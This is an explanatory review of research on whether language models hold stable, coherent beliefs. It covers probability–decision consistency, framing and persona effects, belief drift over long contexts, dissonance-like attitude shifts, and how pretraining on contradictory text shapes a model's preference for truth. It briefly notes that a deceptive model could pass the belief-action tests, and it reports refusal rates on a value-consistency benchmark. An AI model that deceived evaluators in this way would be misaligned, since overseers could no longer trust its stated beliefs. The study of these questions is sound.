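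Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions.

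Twelve of those decisions paired each of four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) with each of three framings. At the 20% threshold, one prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that won four points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. If $z$ is the probability of disease, the bet's expected gain is $4z - (1-z)$, which is positive exactly when $z$ is above 20%. An agent that cares only about the expected result should therefore make the same choice in all three framings.

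Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability reports and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. If a model's reports and decisions had nothing in common, a $z$ inferred from one would not help predict the other.

For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate for framings and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the curves. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

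In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by combining all the other answers. GPT-5.6 Terra's decision thresholds were also close to the ones in the instructions and differed little between framings. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, which Smolin and Wilder note could reflect risk aversion.

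These are strong results, but all 16 prompts concern the same event, so the test would not detect a model that gives the event 60% and its negation 50%. Some of the concordance may also be due to obvious differences between cases. A model that only rated elderly patients with diabetes as riskier than healthy young adults would put many pairs in the right order.

### How much depends on the reasoning

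Smolin and Wilder's branching test measures how specific a belief is to a single instance of a model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then sampled five probabilities after each piece. If the reasoning had no effect on the model's belief, probabilities that followed the same piece would be no more alike than probabilities that followed different pieces.

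The reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case. The other half arose between instances that had the same reasoning in context. Some of the belief comes from what all the instances share, since probabilities given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well. Neither model is among the strongest that Smolin and Wilder tested, and the balance may differ in models that reason more reliably.

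### Acting on a belief and obeying the axioms

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate the question of whether a model's stated beliefs predict its actions from the question of whether those beliefs follow the rules of probability.

For the first question, Yamin and colleagues check two conditions that do not depend on what the model values. First, a stated belief should contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of disease. If the ones it diagnoses as sick are sick more often than the others, the model has used information that its stated probability leaves out. Second, the model's choices should shift steadily toward actions that are better for sick patients as the stated probability rises. The researchers prove that a model meets both conditions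 exactly when its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that the model holds the belief, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet them.

For the second question, they use the law of iterated expectation, which requires an overall probability to equal the weighted average of the probabilities within subgroups. If half of a group of patients have a 30% chance of disease and the other half have a 10% chance, a patient drawn at random has a 20% chance.

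Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decisions contained some information that its stated probabilities did not. The amount was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. There was only one combination in which the choices clearly failed to shift in the right direction as the probability rose. The models did worse on the law of iterated expectation. Their errors were typically much larger than those of a conventional statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and the models that did well on the action tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

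A model's actions can match its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are incoherent. In the share example, the Dutch book works only because the model acts exactly as its stated probabilities recommend. If developers make models act more consistently with what they say but leave the probabilities incoherent, the models may become easier to exploit.

### Why the two main studies disagree

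Pal and colleagues find a systematic gap between what models believe and how they act, while Smolin and Wilder find that one number predicts most of what a capable model does. Much of the difference probably comes from the models tested. Pal and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Smolin and Wilder's best results come from much stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study still show the older pattern, with noisy decisions and a particular reluctance to bet. However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that newer and larger models are generally no better at predicting which tasks they will succeed at, though Claude models do improve.

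The studies also set different standards. For example, a model might accept a bet only when its probability is at least 30 points above the break-even point. Smolin and Wilder could predict its decisions almost perfectly after estimating that threshold, because the decisions would follow its belief in perfect order. Pal and colleagues' market test would often count it as betting on the wrong side, because that test uses the market price as the threshold. Pal and colleagues' search and challenge tests, like the concordance index, measure only order, and their results are much less bleak.

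Noise is another possible explanation. Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from several answers at once, so errors in single answers partly cancel out, while Pal and colleagues compare one forecast with one bet. Noise is a poor explanation for the strongest models, because a single stated probability captures most of their belief, but it could matter a good deal for the older ones. Smolin and Wilder also gave a model the same facts about a case in every prompt, whereas Pal and colleagues revealed the market price only when the model had to bet. Running the newest models on the Metaculus bets, with and without the price in the earlier forecasting prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

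### Consistency without pressure

Even if one belief explains a model's answers, they may be consistent without any pressure to reconcile them. Two accurate thermometers in the same room agree because they respond to the same temperature, without any process that compares and corrects them. Similarly, instances that share weights and read the same patient's profile will tend to agree if the model is good at estimating the risk of disease. Better estimates and better instruction-following would also explain why Smolin and Wilder's results improve with capability.

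Evidence of pressure would have to show that a conflict between beliefs changes something, and one experiment by Pal and colleagues comes close. They asked three smaller models to end their first answer with a percentage for their confidence, then challenged the answer as before. The models' decisions to stand by an answer became more consistent with their confidence, by 0.19 on average when confidence was measured by repeated sampling. The stated percentage could have constrained what the models said next, as in the forecasting experiments within one chat. But the improvement was only 0.01 when confidence was measured by token probabilities, and asking for short answers also improved consistency.

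Yamin and colleagues' results are weak evidence against a general pressure toward coherence. Such a pressure should make a model's probabilities consistent both with one another and with its actions, but the models that did better on one test were not reliably better on the other. The results cover only three models, one of them at two reasoning settings, but they suggest that whatever improves a model's decisions can leave its probabilities in conflict with one another.

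## How beliefs change with personas, framings and long conversations

The conflicts described so far were mostly between a model's answers to different questions, or between its answers and its actions. A model can also give opposite answers to the same question depending on context, for example how the request is worded, which character the model is playing or what text it has just read. Instances with the same weights can therefore contradict each other across conversations. Context could also remove contradictions within a conversation, if the model adjusts its later answers to fit the earlier text.

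### Arguing for whichever side the prompt assumes

In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) measured how much a model's stated values depend on how a question is framed. They used a language model to turn Wikipedia sections on controversies into about 115,000 pairs of prompts, each beginning with "Explain why". In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. A model with a settled view should express it in both answers, even if that means rejecting the premise of one prompt.

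A judge model scores each pair of answers from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). A pair gets 2 if the model refuses both prompts and 0 if it refuses only one. The average score $\bar{s}$ is then converted to a percentage:

$$\text{consistency} = 100 \times \frac{\bar{s}+2}{4}$$

A model that always argues for the side in the prompt should score 0, and one that always expresses the same view should score 100, however objectionable the view. In practice the judge used a narrower range, giving about 8 to a set of answers designed to conflict and 82 to a set designed to agree, while human raters gave 3 and 99.

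| Model | Consistency | Refused one prompt | Refused both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 57.4 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, chat version | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 26.4 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
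| GLM-4.5-Air, pretraining only | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but their own figures suggest that refusals explain little of Claude's lead. Refusing only one prompt in a pair scores 0, which lowers Claude's average. Claude Sonnet 4 would still score about 69 if every pair containing a refusal were excluded. In 15% of pairs, it also told the user that it had too little information to answer either prompt. Even if the judge gave all of those pairs the top score, the rest would average about 63.

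Reasoning helped the Qwen3 models a lot but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Separate instances answer the two prompts, so reasoning can only help by leading both instances to the same view independently.

Low scores on the benchmark show that many models readily assert contradictory things, but not whether their beliefs change from one prompt to the next. Each prompt states a belief as the model's own and asks for the reasons behind it. This is much like assigning a student a side in a school debate, and a student can argue for either side without believing both.

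### Playing a role or changing one's mind

Even a model's factual answers can depend on irrelevant details in the context. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), six models answered questions from five datasets after reading a description of the person asking. On a dataset of biomedical research questions, a description unrelated to the subject cut accuracy by as much as 55% of its original level. A description that matched the subject raised accuracy for almost all the models. Nobody asked the models to play a character, so role-play is not an obvious explanation for the lost accuracy.

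When a prompt assigns a character, a model that gives a false answer may just be acting. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for evidence that could distinguish acting from belief. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Aristotle, and for each wrote 120 false claims that the persona would have accepted. One of the claims for Darwin is that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves.

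Sturgeon and colleagues used three tests. The first presented such a claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The second asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The third used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They scaled its output so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

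After training on 300 in-character answers per persona, Llama identified as the character 98% of the time. But when challenged, it stood by the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It reasoned from the false beliefs 35% of the time, and their probe scores rose by just 0.05. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Models given the persona only through a prompt or examples in the context stood by the false beliefs even less often.

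Open Character Training, a more intensive method, trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama stood by the false beliefs 62% of the time, reasoned from them 70% of the time and denied modern facts much more often than before. But the probe scores rose by only 0.12, so the behavioural tests suggest a larger change than the probe does. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may respond to how plausible a statement is, and a statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it.

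Probes also call for caution because their results can reverse over a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B prewritten conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. Before the conversation, Gemma answered 78% of questions on the subject correctly, and a probe could separate right answers from wrong ones. Afterwards, it answered none correctly, and the probe rated the wrong answers as more factual. Its accuracy on basic science fell only from 99% to 95%.

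This reversal looks much larger than anything Sturgeon and colleagues found with prompts. This may be because the replayed conversations contained strange claims in the model's own voice, while the persona prompts mostly described a character.

But the reversal doesn't look like a lasting change in belief. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether language models are conscious, the internal pattern flipped each time it switched sides. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the patterns follow the role the model is playing. If so, a probe that tracks truth in an empty context may track what the current character would say in a long one. The evidence for a changed belief would be stronger if the change outlasted the role, survived a challenge and affected the model's answers on other subjects.

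### Beliefs after a long discussion or a long book

A model's stated beliefs can also shift as a conversation grows longer, even when it isn't assigned a role. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question in an empty context, had it complete a task that filled the context with text, and then asked the question again. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political questions shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side.

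These percentages measure how often an answer flipped. For each question, the model had to choose between two opposing statements, so a shift of 54.7% means that GPT-5 switched sides in slightly more than half of cases. It doesn't measure how strongly GPT-5 held either view. To measure that, Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's ratings moved an average of 29 points away from the side it had started on.

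The debate questions were also unusually open to dispute. Geng and colleagues chose safety queries that one of the two debating models would answer and the other would refuse, and moral dilemmas on which models from different companies often disagree. The other models switched less often than GPT-5. DeepSeek V3.1 switched in 44% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about 25%. GPT-5's rate rose to 73% when the other model set out to persuade it with relevant facts.

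For the reading task, the models answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion, before and after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing. Their answers generally moved toward the politics of the text. Five of the models switched their answers on 7% to 18% of questions. When the models did their own web research, the rates were lower, at 1.7% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4. GPT-5's low rate suggests that it doesn't often change its political answers at random, although its answers to moral dilemmas may be less stable.

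The models may have been responding to arguments in the texts, as a reasonable reader would. To test this, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. In a smaller experiment with three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 switched its answer in 90% of cases with the full texts, and also in 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. This suggests that a text's general tone can change a model's answers without any argument on the specific issue. But Grok also switched in 90% of cases when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so either part of the text was enough by itself.

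Geng and colleagues also checked whether the models' actions changed. They gave each model a task and a set of made-up tools, where choosing a tool implied taking a side, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. A judge model decided which side each action reflected. After the debates, GPT-5 switched sides in 41% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Claude's statements changed less often, in 25% of cases. Stated beliefs moved mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. These overall rates are only rough evidence that statements and actions follow one belief, because they could be similar even if a model changed its statements on some issues and its actions on others.

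Newer models also move toward views presented in the context, but less readily when those views are far from their own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then reminded each model of its rating and presented an argument for a different one. When the new rating was one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it on average. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. In a small test with factual questions, distance made no significant difference for three of four models, and Qwen 3.7 Max did not move at all. Shifts on moral and political questions may therefore not reliably predict how easily a conversation can change a model's factual beliefs.

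### A choice that never enters the text

In all these experiments, the context contains text that could change the model's beliefs or help keep them stable. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, by Yifan Luo and colleagues, removes that support with a game of 20 Questions in which the model chooses an item without stating it. The model chose from lists of ten numbers or ten entities, such as animals, and another model asked the questions. The researchers measured both contradictions between the answers and drift in the hidden choice.

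Luo and colleagues detected drift by copying the conversation after every turn and asking the model in the copy which item it had chosen. The original conversation continued without this question. The drift rate is the number of changes divided by the number of turns.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, entities | Games with contradictions, numbers | Games with contradictions, entities |
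|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% | 29% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% | 0% | 2% |

The hidden choice changed at least once in nearly every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named a different number after every turn, but its answers never contradicted one another. Reasoning greatly reduced contradictions for DeepSeek and, in the number game, for Seed. In the number game, reasoning made the hidden choice drift more for two models and less for Claude, while in the entity game it did roughly the reverse.

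Luo and colleagues suspect that reasoning models overthink the simpler game. Randomness may also have contributed, since they could not turn it off for some of the reasoning versions. The model may also write its choice in its reasoning, which the software then discards before the next turn.

Calling this "drift" implies that the model chose an item at the start. It may instead not have chosen one, and picked an item that fitted the earlier answers whenever the copy had to name it. In either case, the models could keep to an item when the context stated it.

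In a training experiment by Luo and colleagues, reducing one fault did little to reduce the other. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep its probabilities over the ten numbers close to their starting values. Its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained a contradiction. Ordinary training on example answers to the question about its choice cut the share of games with contradictions from 100% to 14% but left the drift rate at 32%.

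### Whether models adjust their attitudes to fit their own words

People sometimes change an attitude to match something they have said or done. Cognitive dissonance theory explains this as an attempt to relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view and afterwards move toward the position they argued for. The shift is larger when they believe they chose to write the essay, and sometimes occurs only then.

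Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a version of this experiment on GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should give its true opinion without relying on the essay. The model then rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision.

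In the first study, with 50 essays of each type, positive essays raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations relative to the control and negative essays lowered them by 1.8. These effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) are the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Lehr and colleagues call them large by the standards of human experiments, but the comparison is misleading. Repeated answers from one model probably vary much less than answers from different people, so the same change in rating would produce a larger *d* for the model.

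The second study, with 900 essays, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Half the prompts were orders to write a particular essay. The others were instructions to choose freely, with a note that one type would be more useful.

| Essay | Effect when ordered (*d*) | Effect when "chosen" (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Against Putin | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The added effect of choice was statistically significant in both directions, and it remained after Lehr and colleagues adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays' quality and positivity. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like the human drive for consistency, and even like a sense of self. They think this is probably "emergent mimicry" without conscious experience of dissonance.

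A simpler explanation for most of the shift, which Lehr and colleagues raise themselves, is that a language model continues text, and praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. Ordering the model to write the essay produced about three quarters of the shift seen when it had a choice, whereas people ordered to write an essay usually change their attitudes little. Only the remaining quarter, which depended on choice, resembles dissonance.

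Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested the simpler explanation by supplying the essay themselves. GPT-4o's ratings still shifted in the direction of the essay, even though it hadn't written the essay and so had no writing of its own to justify. This is strong evidence that the basic effect doesn't require self-consistency. But they repeated only the first study, so they didn't test whether choice adds to the effect. They point out that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt often alter a model's output, and that the instruction to choose freely could be one such change. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say that new data refute the criticism and repeat that they had claimed only mimicry.

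Imitation could also explain the effect of choice. In human writing, people often defend what they freely chose and disown what someone forced on them, and a model that predicts such text well may reproduce the difference. That would still count as coherence pressure in the functional sense if a conflict between the essay and the rating caused the change, but the experiment doesn't isolate conflict as the cause.

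Other experiments do suggest that a model gives special weight to text presented as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model was more likely to keep its first answer when that answer remained visible. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the first answer visible and 31.3% of the time with it hidden, an insignificant difference. The other model's answer should have been about equally good evidence, so the attribution itself seems to have mattered. This makes Cummins and colleagues' claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's seem too strong.

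Wang and Koch found a similar effect with answers that the models had never given. They showed each model a rating that differed from its own and described it as a previous answer from the model, the user or another AI. The models were generally more influenced by the rating when the prompt presented it as their own.

However, language models don't reliably show the attitude change that dissonance theory predicts. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulations of three classic experiments, with language models playing the participants. In one of the original experiments, people told someone else that a boring task was interesting. The simulated participants showed no attitude change in any condition unless the researchers built a psychological theory of attitude change into how the participants made decisions.

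### Agreement with the text and agreement between beliefs

GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing an essay in his favor, although letting the essay influence the rating went against its instructions. The essay was written on request, so it didn't contradict a low opinion of him and left the model no conflict to resolve. A better test of coherence pressure would present the same essay once as a writing exercise and once as the model's sincere view. Only the sincere version would conflict with a low rating, so the rating should rise more in that case if the model is responding to conflict, and about equally in both if it is merely continuing the essay's tone.

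Only two of the changes described here clearly make a model's statements more consistent, and both work within a single conversation. Reasoning made DeepSeek's answers in the guessing game less contradictory, and a model was more likely to repeat an earlier answer when that answer was visible. Opposing framings, personas, debates and long texts mostly change what a model asserts, and so add disagreements between instances. For example, a Grok 4 instance that has just read a conservative book may oppose a policy that another Grok 4 instance supports. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that different evidence would excuse this disagreement, but the excuse is weaker if the book's tone is enough to cause it.

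A model's tendency to agree with its own earlier words can also increase disagreement between its answers in different conversations. When a model is falsely told that it gave a certain answer earlier, moving toward that answer makes the conversation more consistent but takes the model further from the judgment it gives without the false claim.

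## What pretraining on contradictory text rewards

The text in one conversation can't make a separate conversation agree with it, but both use the same weights, which pretraining shapes using text by authors who often disagree. A penalty for contradictions between documents could make a model more consistent across conversations, but the training loss rewards something else, as a small example shows.

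### Two newsletters that disagree

Suppose half of the training text about a drug comes from a newsletter that always states that the drug works. The other half comes from a newsletter that always states that it doesn't. Whenever the text takes a side, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that side, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a fraction $p$ of the contexts continue with "works" and the model gives that continuation probability $q$, the average loss is

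$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $q = p$, so the best prediction depends on how much the context reveals about the source.

| What the context reveals | Best prediction | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 0.5 for each side | 0.693 (ln 2) |
| A cue that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 for the side the cue suggests | 0.500 |
| The source, with certainty | 1 for that source's side | 0 |

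In the last row, the model completes one newsletter with the claim that the drug works and the other with the claim that it doesn't, and its loss is zero. If it made the same claim in both, giving "works" a probability of 99%, its loss would be 0.01 in the first and 4.61 in the second, an average of 2.31.

The loss for a whole corpus is a sum of such terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{d}\sum_{t} \ln P_\theta\big(x_{d,t} \mid x_{d,<t}\big)$$

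Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_{d,t}$ is token $t$ of document $d$, and $x_{d,<t}$ is the text before it. Each term contains a prediction in only one context, so the loss does not directly penalise contradictions between the model's answers in different contexts.

The ideal predictor is still coherent about text, because its predictions of what each newsletter will print fit a single probability distribution. If we read the same predictions as beliefs about the drug, they are incoherent. The predictor would pay 1 for a bet that returns 1 if the drug works and 1 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't, so it would be certain to lose 1. This difference may be why Imran and colleagues found that larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely in their text predictions, even though models' answers about the world often conflict.

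Small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can come close to this ideal. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained them on artificial sequences from randomly drawn sources. The best possible predictor is given how the sources are generated but must infer from the sequence which source produced it. In one test, the sequences came from three families of source and were not labeled by family. After four tokens, the predictions of four-layer transformers were at most about 0.005 bits worse than the ideal ones.

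The source doesn't need a name for a model to benefit from identifying it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, analyse texts that each state two facts. With probability $\rho$ both facts are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first fact whether the text is reliable reduces its loss on the second by

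$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

provided that there are very many possible wrong answers. The saving is greatest, at 0.693 nats, when half the texts are reliable. Small transformers trained on such texts first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true contexts from false ones. "True" here means only that an answer is the most frequent one in training.

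This saving requires false statements to occur together. In a set of labelled news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.1% of the event descriptions with a definite label were false. Their figures imply that if one description is false, another in the same article has about a 4.3% chance of being false too. But this is weak evidence about unreliable authors, because the labels record whether an event happened, and an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

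Developers can also give a model each document's source directly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address before its text made pretraining more efficient. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. But models trained this way may get less practice at inferring the source from the text. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they were worse than models trained without metadata at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but not from a longer one.

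### How shared weights connect separate documents

Pretraining can still make answers agree indirectly, because one set of weights produces them all. If the two newsletters agree about the drug's chemistry, a model can store the chemistry once and use it for both. Storing their disagreement takes extra capacity, and a model may not use capacity that way if one view is rare. If 1% of the text says that the drug fails, a model that always gives "works" a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.056 nats on that prediction. Learning to recognise the dissenting source could reduce the loss by at most that amount, and a model with limited capacity might reduce its total loss more by learning something else.

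*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) formalises this trade-off as a total description length, $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$, where the first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the second is the number needed to describe the data given the model. On this account, a learner moves to a more complex solution once it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model. The saving grows with the amount of data, so storing a disagreement may reduce the total for a large corpus even if it would not for a small one. If this is right, limited capacity should do less to remove contradictions as developers train larger models on more text.

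Sharing also helps only where the data have something in common. In one of Feder and Urbanke's artificial sources, the same tokens tended to be frequent whatever came before them. When a token appeared for the first time, a transformer could use the rest of the sequence to improve its guess about what came next by 0.79 bits. In a source without this shared pattern, the improvement was less than 0.0005 bits. This pooling happened within one sequence, but training across documents similarly rewards reusing information that helps and keeping apart what differs.

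Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found an effect of this kind between documents. They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on separate documents that defined the aliases or answered questions about them. Each definition began with one of two random tags, the first used only for definitions that matched the answers and the second only for definitions that didn't. They then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions about them. Its answers to new questions showed that it had absorbed the definitions with the reliable tag more fully.

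A definition that agreed with the answers helped the model predict them, and this changed how the model learned from later text, even though nothing in the loss compared the documents. The effect was small but significant, and it was stronger in larger models. It did not fully carry over to a more direct test, in which the model did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen.

A model may treat writing style as a sign of reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of fictional people. When newspaper-style and novel-style versions disagreed, the model favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of test statements. In another experiment, the researchers attributed the conflicting claims to invented newspapers. The model came to prefer the newspapers whose other claims agreed with most of the training text, and it had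 almost no preference when both sides had equal support. Agreement between documents can therefore determine which side of a later conflict the model favours.

Favouring one side of a contradiction doesn't remove the other from a model's weights. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued pretraining four models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had two contradictory biographies. They compared these models with versions trained without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, next-token predictions became steadily more certain until layer 40 in both versions. After that, they became less certain in the version trained on contradictions and kept becoming more certain in the other.

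Pham and colleagues then amplified the 30 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that most favoured the fact the model had not chosen. Its answer switched to that fact in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For conflicts about real people and events, the rate was 48% to 78%. The rejected fact was evidently still available to the model. They found no set of heads that resolved conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits store the conflicting facts and the prompt determines which one the model uses. They call this conclusion suggestive, partly because their search for a general mechanism was coarse.

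### Correct answers against random and systematic errors

Correct statements might still have an advantage over false ones, because they follow from rules that apply to many cases. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In the other, all the errors for a given type of problem came from one false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$ instead of $ab+ac$.

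The two solutions follow the same prompt, so nothing reveals which one is coming. This is the first row of the newsletter table, and a model that minimised the loss perfectly would give each solution 50%. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability against every error that the generator could have produced:

$$s = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

Here $s$ is the share, $c$ is the model's probability for the correct solution, and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are its probabilities for the $n$ possible errors.

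The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% against random errors. The figure was 59.4% on a similar corpus. Since the loss by itself favours an even split, the extra nine points must come from how a limited model learns. The correct solutions follow a pattern that also helps with other problems, whereas a model would have to memorise each random error separately.

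Consistent errors had no such disadvantage. Against the false rules, the correct solution's share was 43.5% to 48.8% across four model sizes. The false solutions led slightly, mostly because they were shorter on average and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

Frequency mattered much more. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred its answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Models also did not favour true paragraphs over consistently false ones in ordinary prose. They were trained on a mixture of original Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs in which every "France" had been changed to "Japan" and other names had been changed just as systematically.

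#### Why pairwise comparisons exaggerate the preference

Earlier studies usually compared a correct answer with a single incorrect one, which can overstate a model's preference for truth. Krestnikov's 86-million-weight model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of such pairs, but each problem had about 12 possible random errors on average. A model that had learned only that half of the solutions were correct could give the correct one a probability of 50% and divide the rest among the errors, about 4% each. The correct solution would then win every comparison, even though the incorrect solutions together were just as probable.

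Comparing probabilities instead of counting wins removes only part of the exaggeration. The correct solution's share was 77.6% against just the one error in the corpus, which is 27.6 points above an even split and three times the excess against all possible errors. Models with fewer than 86 million weights had pairwise accuracies of 72% to 89% on this corpus, but their shares were below 50%. Very small models also assign probability to answers that appear nowhere in their training data, so these low shares don't show a preference for errors.

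#### Errors the model can predict

The random and systematic errors differ in several ways, so Krestnikov ran a further test that kept the set of possible errors the same and varied only how the error that appeared in the training text was chosen. In the "learnable" version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. The models in this test had 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, though not every version was run at every size.

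| How the training text chose the false answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By a fixed formula that the models never learned | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| By two or three digits, which the models partly learned | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| By one digit, which the models learned | 43.1% to 44.7% |

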